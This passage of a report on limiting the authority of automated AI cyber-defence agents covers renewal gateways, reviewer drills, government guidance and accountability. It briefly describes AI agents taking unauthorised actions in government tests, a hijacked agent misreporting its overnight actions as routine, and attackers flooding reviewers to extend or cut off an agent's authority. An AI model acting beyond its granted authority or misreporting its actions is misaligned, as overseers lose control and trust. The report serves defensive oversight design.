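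| Changes since the last renewal | IT moved the order-processing server onto the sales network | Limits that now cover something the business cannot lose |

In this case the head of the SOC should keep the laptop isolated and let the supplier's block end at 06:30. Before the next window opens, they should also remove the order-processing server from the systems the automated defence may act on. With a single "approve" button, they would not have seen that these were three separate decisions.

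The gateway should compile the renewal request from its own log and from the security tools. If the AI agent wrote it, a hijacked agent could describe what it did overnight as routine. The request should fit on one screen, and the person should be able to open the underlying records.

A renewal request needs evidence even after a quiet night, because a monitoring failure can also leave the log empty. The request could state how many machines were reporting, whether any logs stopped arriving, and whether the system detected a harmless test alert that the team had planted.

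The screen should have no option selected in advance. The person can renew the authority, narrow it, let it lapse or withdraw it at once, and then decide whether to keep or release each containment still in force. The box for the reason should start empty. People can still paste the same sentence every day, as the emergency notices show, so the gateway should store the reasons so that repetition is easy to find.

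### Who renews, and when

The person who renews should know the network, have time to read the request and face no penalty for refusing. The last condition is hard to meet because a manager who lets authority lapse an hour before an attack will look worse than one who carelessly renews it for months. The organisation can reduce this pressure by stating in writing that a reasoned refusal is acceptable and by making sure analysts can take over the work.

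At a change of shift, the person coming on duty decides whether to renew permission for the next window. The outgoing analyst first explains which containments are still in force, what evidence supports each one and what nobody has checked yet, then stays to answer questions while the incoming person decides. If the outgoing analyst renewed just before leaving, the next shift would inherit a permission that none of its members had examined.

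If the relief analyst doesn't arrive, the outgoing analyst could extend the authority once, for perhaps an hour, and alert the accountable person's deputy. The right to renew should pass to the incoming shift, so that someone who has gone home can't extend the authority from a phone without seeing the handover.

After several renewals in a row, a second person should review the decision. Under Oregon's rule on restraint, in Public.Law's *OAR 309-033-0732 Time Limits*, a second practitioner must examine the patient and give an opinion after each 24 hours of continuous restraint before anyone extends it. A team could apply the same interval to an isolated machine or a disabled account. If the team expects to renew an authority window indefinitely, a daily second opinion would soon become routine, and a weekly one is probably enough.

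The second person should see the evidence before learning what the first one decided. Two reviewers who each caught 13.6% of bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did, would together catch 25% if their mistakes were independent, but still only 13.6% if the second followed the first. In a small team, the second person could come from IT operations or from the department that has lost the use of its machine.

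### Floods of requests

A faulty detection rule that isolates 50 laptops can produce 50 renewal requests, and an attacker can deliberately produce as many by provoking false alerts. A reviewer who answers all 50 has handled as many requests as the testers who refused only 5% of dangerous commands.

The gateway should therefore combine requests with the same cause into one that shows the detection rule, the number of machines and a sample of the evidence. The agent shouldn't be able to send renewal requests itself or repeat one after a refusal. A new request should need new evidence, which the gateway can check for by comparing the new request with the old one.

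Each reviewer also needs a limit on requests per shift, with the excess going to someone else. Claude Code has a comparable limit. If its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent switches from automatic review to manual approval. A defence team might similarly suspend a workflow after three refusals and investigate it.

Requests above the maximum must never count as approved, or an attacker could extend the system's authority by sending enough of them. But if they lapse, an attacker could switch the defence off by sending a flood of requests. Renewals of authority windows should therefore have their own queue, separate from requests about individual blocks and isolations, so that those requests can't fill it. Isolated machines should stay isolated while their requests wait, and a flood of requests should trigger an alert.

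### Signs that renewal has become routine

A team can track five measures from records it should already have.

| Measure | Warning sign | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue renewals | A window closed on Monday and nobody has decided by Thursday | The team is living with a temporary fallback, or the system is still acting without authority |
| Renewals without evidence | An approval with no record of the system's recent performance | The person renewed from habit |
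| Time from a warning event to a changed setting | Two false isolations in one week, and the system still acts alone a month later | Nobody reopened the decision, or nobody changed the tool |
| Differences between the recorded limits and the tool's settings | The record allows workstations only, but the tool can also isolate servers | Someone changed the tool without a decision |
| Incidents that began with a permitted action | An isolation within the limits stops production | The team misjudged the risk, or a safeguard failed |

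An overdue renewal can also mean that nobody needs the permission. If the analysts manage well for a week without automatic isolation, the accountable person should consider withdrawing the permission instead of renewing it late.

Renewals without evidence are the clearest sign that the renewal process is failing. Requiring staff to attach evidence doesn't solve the problem, because they can attach a report they haven't read. If someone approves renewals in four seconds or gives the same reason 30 times in a row, it is worth talking to them.

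The proportion of renewal requests that reviewers refuse is weak evidence of how well they judge them. If 98% of requests deserve approval, a reviewer who approves 98% may be judging every request correctly or choosing at random which 2% to refuse. To tell the difference, the team needs some requests for which it already knows the right answer.

### A drill with requests that people should refuse

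Anthropic's experiment provides a model for such a test. The gateway occasionally replaces a real renewal request with an invented one, records the decision, then reveals the drill and shows the real request. Approving or refusing the invented request does not change the system's authority. The invented request has to arrive early enough to leave time for the real decision, and the gateway should cancel the drill if an incident is under way.

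Someone outside the shift writes the requests, each with a fault that a careful reader could find:

- The action limits now include the finance servers, which nobody approved.
- Three hours of logs are missing from the middle of the night.
- The same detection rule isolated six laptops, and the help desk has already released five of them as mistakes.
- A server migration starts at 20:00, inside the next window.
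- The evidence for extending a block is identical to the evidence from three days ago.

The set also needs requests that look alarming but deserve approval, such as a night with 12 isolations that analysts have confirmed as correct. Without them, a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything, and doing the same in practice would leave the system without authority to act during a real attack.

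The drill can also test whether the evidence changes the reviewer's decision. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a study of how to explain alerts to analysts, counted how often participants changed their first judgement after reading an explanation. A team can ask the reviewer for one answer based on the summary and another after opening the records. If the answer never changes, even when the fault appears only in the records, the reviewer isn't using them.

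One drill every two weeks gives 26 results a year. With three renewals a day, about one request in 40 is a drill, which is too rare for reviewers to anticipate. Early results will be uncertain. If reviewers refuse nine of the first ten faulty requests, their true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to almost 100%. Staff should know that drills happen, but they must treat every suspicious request as real, because an attacker could benefit if they dismissed a real one as a test.

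When a reviewer misses a fault, the team should first examine the request. The important line may have been at the bottom, or the reviewer may have had 20 other requests that morning. The team can shorten the request, divide requests among more reviewers or choose a reviewer who knows the affected systems better, and then repeat the drill. If reviewers still approve most of the faulty requests, the team should stop counting renewal as a safeguard and set the action limits as if the authority never expired.

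## Writing the limit into rules and naming who answers for it

A team that sets its own time limit can drop it the first time a lapse causes trouble. An outside rule would be harder to drop, but neither the main cyber security guidance of 2026 nor the EU's AI and infrastructure laws set a maximum number of hours for automated response. Some of these documents come close enough to doing so that a team could borrow their wording.

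### The Five Eyes guidance

In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) published joint advice on AI agents of every kind. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) contains three recommendations about time. Organisations should limit an agent's permissions to the resources, operations and "timeframes needed", and replace long-lived passwords and keys with ones that expire when the job is done. Agents should not hand authority to other agents on their own initiative without "explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains".

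An authority window fits all three, but none requires a person to renew it. An agent that automatically receives a new key every hour would satisfy the advice on keys. The agencies give no durations and don't discuss how long a block or an isolation should last.

The agencies do explain why checking authority once is not enough. In one of their scenarios, a customer support agent gets broad access when it starts and keeps relying on that first decision. An attacker who has compromised a scheduling component can then use account functions that should need a fresh check each time. They recommend checking every request at a central point, as the gateway described earlier does.

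The advice on human oversight is stricter than a time limit. Organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and a person should approve any high-impact action beforehand. The designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. When an agent is uncertain, it should stop and refer the matter to a person.

Isolating a laptop at 02:10 may or may not count as low-risk. Later in May, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published separate guidance on using AI for cyber defence, which recommends that autonomous actions be "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Isolating a workstation fits that description, but it also changes the machine's state, and the same list calls for a person to approve "high impact or state-changing actions". Taken literally, the two recommendations leave a defence agent almost nothing to do alone, because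 any action that can be reversed is also one that changes something.

A more workable reading counts advance approval as approval. The same guidance supports this reading, since under it AI would run several response playbooks at once at machine speed while people oversee the high-impact decisions. A team that relies on this reading should say so in writing and keep the list of actions it has approved.

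### Britain's interim advice

The NCSC published advice on AI agents in May 2026 and again on 20 August. The May post, which New Business republished, recommends giving agents the least access they need "for the shortest time required" and limiting when they can act. This is close to an authority window, but the post does not mention renewal.

The August advice followed several incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had authorised. CIR Magazine describes a government-backed safety assessment in July that found 19 such actions involving real people or organisations across ten test runs. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants named people or groups to be responsible for an agent's activity, and keys and passwords to expire as soon as is workable. The NCSC suggests running agents during office hours first, then on nights and weekends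 once the controls have proved effective.

This advice is sensible for a trial, but Sophos found that attackers launch most ransomware outside office hours, when the defence agent would be switched off. A team that follows the advice should set an end date for the trial and make sure an analyst can respond at night until then.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports the NCSC's advice that organisations regularly reassess whether an agent's autonomy is still proportionate to the risk they accept. This is the closest the NCSC comes to recommending renewal, but an agent keeps its authority if nobody does the reassessment.

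The NCSC is firmer about emergency shutdown, saying that an organisation should always be able to halt an agent immediately. This may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the AI model as well as stopping the program. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in its standard for government bodies, also asks for a way to restore the last known safe state. For a defence agent, that state is hard to identify, because reconnecting every isolated laptop would restore the network as it was before the agent acted, including any intruders. A shutdown should therefore leave machines isolated and give a person a list of them.

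All of this is advice, and the NCSC plans to replace its August version with formal guidance.

### European law and infrastructure standards

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. High-risk uses include safety components used in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

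Most automated cyber defence probably falls outside that category. Recital 55 of the Act says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A recital guides how a law is interpreted and is not binding by itself, but the intention is clear. Software that only isolates laptops at a power company would not become high-risk just because it runs there. A product that also shuts down a turbine when it detects tampering might, because it no longer serves cybersecurity alone. Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene but sets no time limit on the system's authority to act.

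The EU's NIS2 Directive covers cyber security in energy, transport, health and other important sectors. It requires organisations to have procedures for handling incidents, but sets no limit on how long software may respond alone. It does set reporting deadlines, with an early warning due within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72. Since the directive defines an incident partly by loss of availability, a false positive that takes down an essential service could be reportable. Management must approve and oversee the organisation's security measures, so a board can't leave automated isolation entirely to the SOC.

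Technical standards leave a similar gap. Yazdinejad and colleagues point out that the cybersecurity framework from the US standards agency NIST and the IEC 62443 standards for industrial control systems both assume that operators coordinate a response step by step. Automated defence may cut off part of the network before that coordination starts.

### The military precedent

The clearest rule on time comes from weapons policy. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires measures that give sufficient confidence that a weapon will finish an engagement within a timeframe and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input" before continuing.

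Scharre (2023) notes that the original directive limited only the time, while the 2023 version adds a limit on area and allows for other constraints. It also weakens the requirement by replacing "ensure" with "sufficient confidence".

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons applies to those that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects the common belief that American policy requires a person to authorise every engagement. Even an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements publicly repeated this mistake in 2021. Because a person need not authorise each engagement, the directive's limit on time and area does the same job as an authority window.

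An earlier version of the US Department of Defense directive covered two situations that resemble a network under attack. It let supervised autonomous weapons defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks that were too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided the weapons did not select people as targets. If communications were lost, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform could not choose targets that an authorised person had not already selected.

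The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants binding international rules that ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict all others. The restrictions would cover the types of target, the duration, scale and area of use, and the presence of civilians. People would also have to supervise the weapons and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. The limits on duration, area and scale are meant to allow human judgement and control "in relation to a specific attack", according to an earlier ICRC statement, *Autonomous weapons*.

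That reason applies well to cyber defence. A commander can judge who is likely to be in a valley this afternoon, but not next month. Similarly, the head of the SOC can judge tonight's network, but not what it will look like in three weeks, after IT has changed it.

The American directive also has a useful expiry rule, under which a system that reaches its limit can continue only if a person decides it should. Both texts combine time with other limits. For a network, a list of machines replaces the geographic area, and a cap on isolations replaces the ICRC's limit on scale.

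Other parts carry over badly. The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it is only an analogy even for the American military. It has nothing comparable to an effect lifetime, because nobody can reverse a missile strike when a timer runs out. Ending an engagement stops the weapon from doing further harm, but an intruder may resume once a machine's isolation ends. The ICRC's condition that no civilians be present has no equivalent in an office, where almost every machine belongs to an ordinary user.

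Neither text specifies a limit in hours. The directive refers to what commanders and operators intend, which an auditor can check only if someone has written it down. Exceptions can also weaken a rule. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the United States to review autonomous weapons transparently and to limit its use of waivers. A security team's equivalent of a waiver is an emergency extension, which the team should log and count separately from ordinary renewals.

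### Who answers for the harm

Naming an accountable person settles who must explain a decision. Who pays is a separate question, which depends on contracts and national law.

According to DIGIT, the NCSC says a person must be accountable for deploying an agent and for its access, its safeguards and the consequences. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* adds that an organisation should decide before deployment who owns the system, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. In a small team, one person may fill several of these roles. The NCSC also wants responsible people to have the power and the incentive to intervene.

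The agencies leave the details to each organisation. A company could divide responsibility for its time limit as follows.

Suppose the system wrongly isolates the sales manager's laptop at 02:10, inside a valid time window and within its action limits. The accountable person answers for having allowed such isolations at that level of confidence with nobody on shift, and the on-call analyst does not, having had no part in that decision. The vendor answers if the product did not work as promised, for example if it isolated a server although the company had restricted it to workstations.

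**Harm after a lapse.** If the system isolates a laptop after its authority has ended, enforcement of the limit has failed, even if the alert was correct. Whoever runs the gateway is responsible, along with the vendor if the product failed to apply the expiry. If the system stops when its authority ends and an intruder then compromises a second laptop, the harm results from the design, and the person who chose the expiry rule and the staffing has to justify both. An analyst who ignored the renewal request without a good reason shares the responsibility, but a company that sent the request only to that analyst's phone at 05:00 can't put all the blame on the analyst.

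**Harm after a careless renewal.** A manager who renews a block without reading the request answers to the company for doing so. The renewal is still valid, so the company can't tell a supplier that the block was unauthorised. Inside the company, the record of what the screen showed helps establish who was at fault. If it showed that the order-processing server had moved onto the sales network and the manager approved in four seconds, the fault is largely the manager's. If the request left out the move, the person who designed the request has more to explain. In either case, a company that asks one person for dozens of renewals a day shares the blame.

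A business that loses orders because of a wrongful block may find it difficult to recover money from the vendor. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but compensates individuals, not companies. The business will usually depend on its contract with the vendor, so the contract should require the product to obey both time limits, keep the logs an investigation needs and report any action that fails to expire.

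The accountable person can expect little sympathy after an outage. Martin reports that the NCSC's Dave Chismon said some boards would see little difference between a successful attack and a defensive mistake that cuts off the company's systems. This is a reason for the board to approve the action limits before the first incident.

### Effects on other companies and countries

The supplier whose address the system blocks at 02:30 never agreed to the company's time limit and may not know about the block. The effects can be larger for infrastructure, because isolating a substation in one country may disrupt a neighbour's grid, and the neighbour may mistake the disruption for a hostile act.

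International rules offer little help. According to Yazdinejad and colleagues, the United Nations' norms for cyberspace concern the deliberate conduct of states, but private companies operate most defence systems. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process calls for developers to manage risks throughout a system's life but doesn't specify who is responsible when automated defences in one country affect another. The OECD's recommendation on AI calls for transparency and accountability but doesn't apply them to responses that take milliseconds.

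The paper's remedy is for operators to agree in advance on notices to neighbours whose systems an action may affect, common standards for autonomy limits and audits, communication channels, and shared terminology. The paper proposes judging the arrangement partly by notification latency, the time a notice takes to arrive, which has to be short compared with the effect lifetime. If a block lasts four hours and the notice takes six, the supplier learns of the block after it has ended.

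A useful notice gives the affected address, the start and end times, and a contact who can lift the block early. The company should send another notice after any renewal, since the end time has changed. It should send every notice through a channel it has agreed with the supplier, such as a phone call, because an intruder in the supplier's network may be reading the supplier's email.

Shared terminology matters because "isolated until 06:00" could refer to the effect lifetime or the authority window, and to either company's time zone. To help with attribution, the NCSC's August advice suggests that agents use internet addresses that outsiders can trace to the owner, and include identifying information in what they send. A supplier that notices unusual traffic from a defence agent can then find out whom to call. A silently blocked connection doesn't identify the agent's owner, so the notice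 is still necessary.

### Testing a written limit

Yazdinejad and colleagues also propose criteria for judging each part of their scheme. The table applies them to a company that isolates laptops automatically.

| Part of the scheme | Criteria | What to check for laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on autonomy | All types of action listed; limits on place, time and function; every action traceable to a policy | Whether each isolation matches a permission that was valid at that moment |
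| Calling a person | Rate of unnecessary calls; risk of missed calls; consistent thresholds | How often the system woke an analyst for nothing, and how often it should have called and did not |
| Audit | Complete reconstruction; reliable timing; outsiders can verify the records | Whether an outsider can rebuild the night of the 02:10 isolation from the logs |
| Coordination | Speed of notices; shared meanings; compatible assurance | How soon a contractor learned that the system had isolated its computer |

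The criteria have no pass marks, so an operator or regulator would have to set them. Without them, a ten-year window would satisfy the time-limit requirement. The criteria also don't test whether renewal is a real decision, so a company where people approve every renewal could meet all of them. The drills described earlier can test this.

The paper proposes records that link each event to the system's input, assessment and action, so that events can be reconstructed. The records should identify the model and policy versions in use and be cryptographically protected against tampering.

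### A specimen grant for isolating office computers

The grant below fits on one page. All its values are invented, and a team would need to replace them with its own.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop password theft and ransomware from spreading between office computers |
| Action allowed | Isolate a computer from everything except the security tools, on an alert with at least 90% confidence |
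| Assets covered | Laptops and desktops on the office asset list |
| Caps | 5 computers per incident and 20 per window; an analyst must approve any more |
| Forbidden assets | Servers, domain controllers, plant-control computers, the gateway, renewers' computers, all user accounts |
| Authority window | 12 hours, closing at 07:00 and 19:00 London time |
| Effect lifetime | 4 hours if a follow-up scan finds no malicious program; otherwise until a person reviews the isolation, with an alert to the deputy after 2 hours |
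| Expiry rule | When the window lapses, existing isolations continue on their own timers and new ones need approval. When an isolation lapses, the gateway reconnects the computer and checks that the release worked |
| Accountable person | Head of the SOC |
| Renewer | The incoming shift lead, or the deputy if absent; may narrow or withdraw the authority but not widen it |
| Evidence for renewal | Isolations since the last renewal and their current evidence, harm to users, changes to the network, gaps in the logs, result of a test alert |
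| Early suspension | Two false isolations in a quarter, a failed release test or loss of the logs; every isolation then needs approval |
| Outside parties | If the computer belongs to a contractor, phone its security contact within 30 minutes |
| Log | Alert, evidence, action, times, model and grant versions, renewer and reason; kept for 12 months where the agent cannot write |
| End of this grant | 5 March 2027; no renewal can run past this date |

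Under this grant, the system isolates the sales manager's laptop at 02:10. The scan finds the password-stealing program, so the laptop stays isolated. The deputy gets an alert at 04:10 if nobody has reviewed the isolation by then. If the scan had found nothing, the laptop would have reconnected at 06:10, and the window would have stayed open for another 50 minutes in case the copying resumed.

A repeated mistake on a computer with a clean scan can last at most 16 hours, the window plus one effect lifetime. If the scan wrongly reports a malicious program, no timer ends the isolation, so the company depends on the deputy to act on the alert. The scan can also miss a real intruder, so a team that doesn't trust its scanner should keep every isolation in place until review.

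The end date matters because shift leads can renew only what the grant allows. The head of the SOC has to write a new grant every three months and can reconsider the caps, the assets and both time limits each time.

An auditor should read the grant and test whether the running system complies with it. Some of the questions below are adapted from those the Australian Signals Directorate suggests asking vendors.

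1. Can the accountable person change the system's authority today? Ask them to remove one group of computers and check that the system obeys.
2. Do the tool's settings match the grant? Export them and compare the assets, caps and times line by line.
3. Can the agent act without the gateway? Try to isolate a test computer directly from the agent's account.
4. What happens when nobody renews? Let a test window lapse, then check that existing isolations continue on their own timers and a new one waits for approval.
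5. Does the release work on every type of computer the grant covers, including those that connect through a VPN?
6. Can someone outside the SOC reconstruct five past isolations from the log alone, including who had renewed the authority and what that person saw?
7. How have renewers done in drills with faulty requests, and what did the company change after the failures?
8. How long did it take to tell the last contractor whose computer the system isolated?
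9. What does the product do if its AI model fails or reports low confidence, and has the company tested this?
10. Who pays if the product keeps acting after its authority expires? Find the clause in the vendor's contract.
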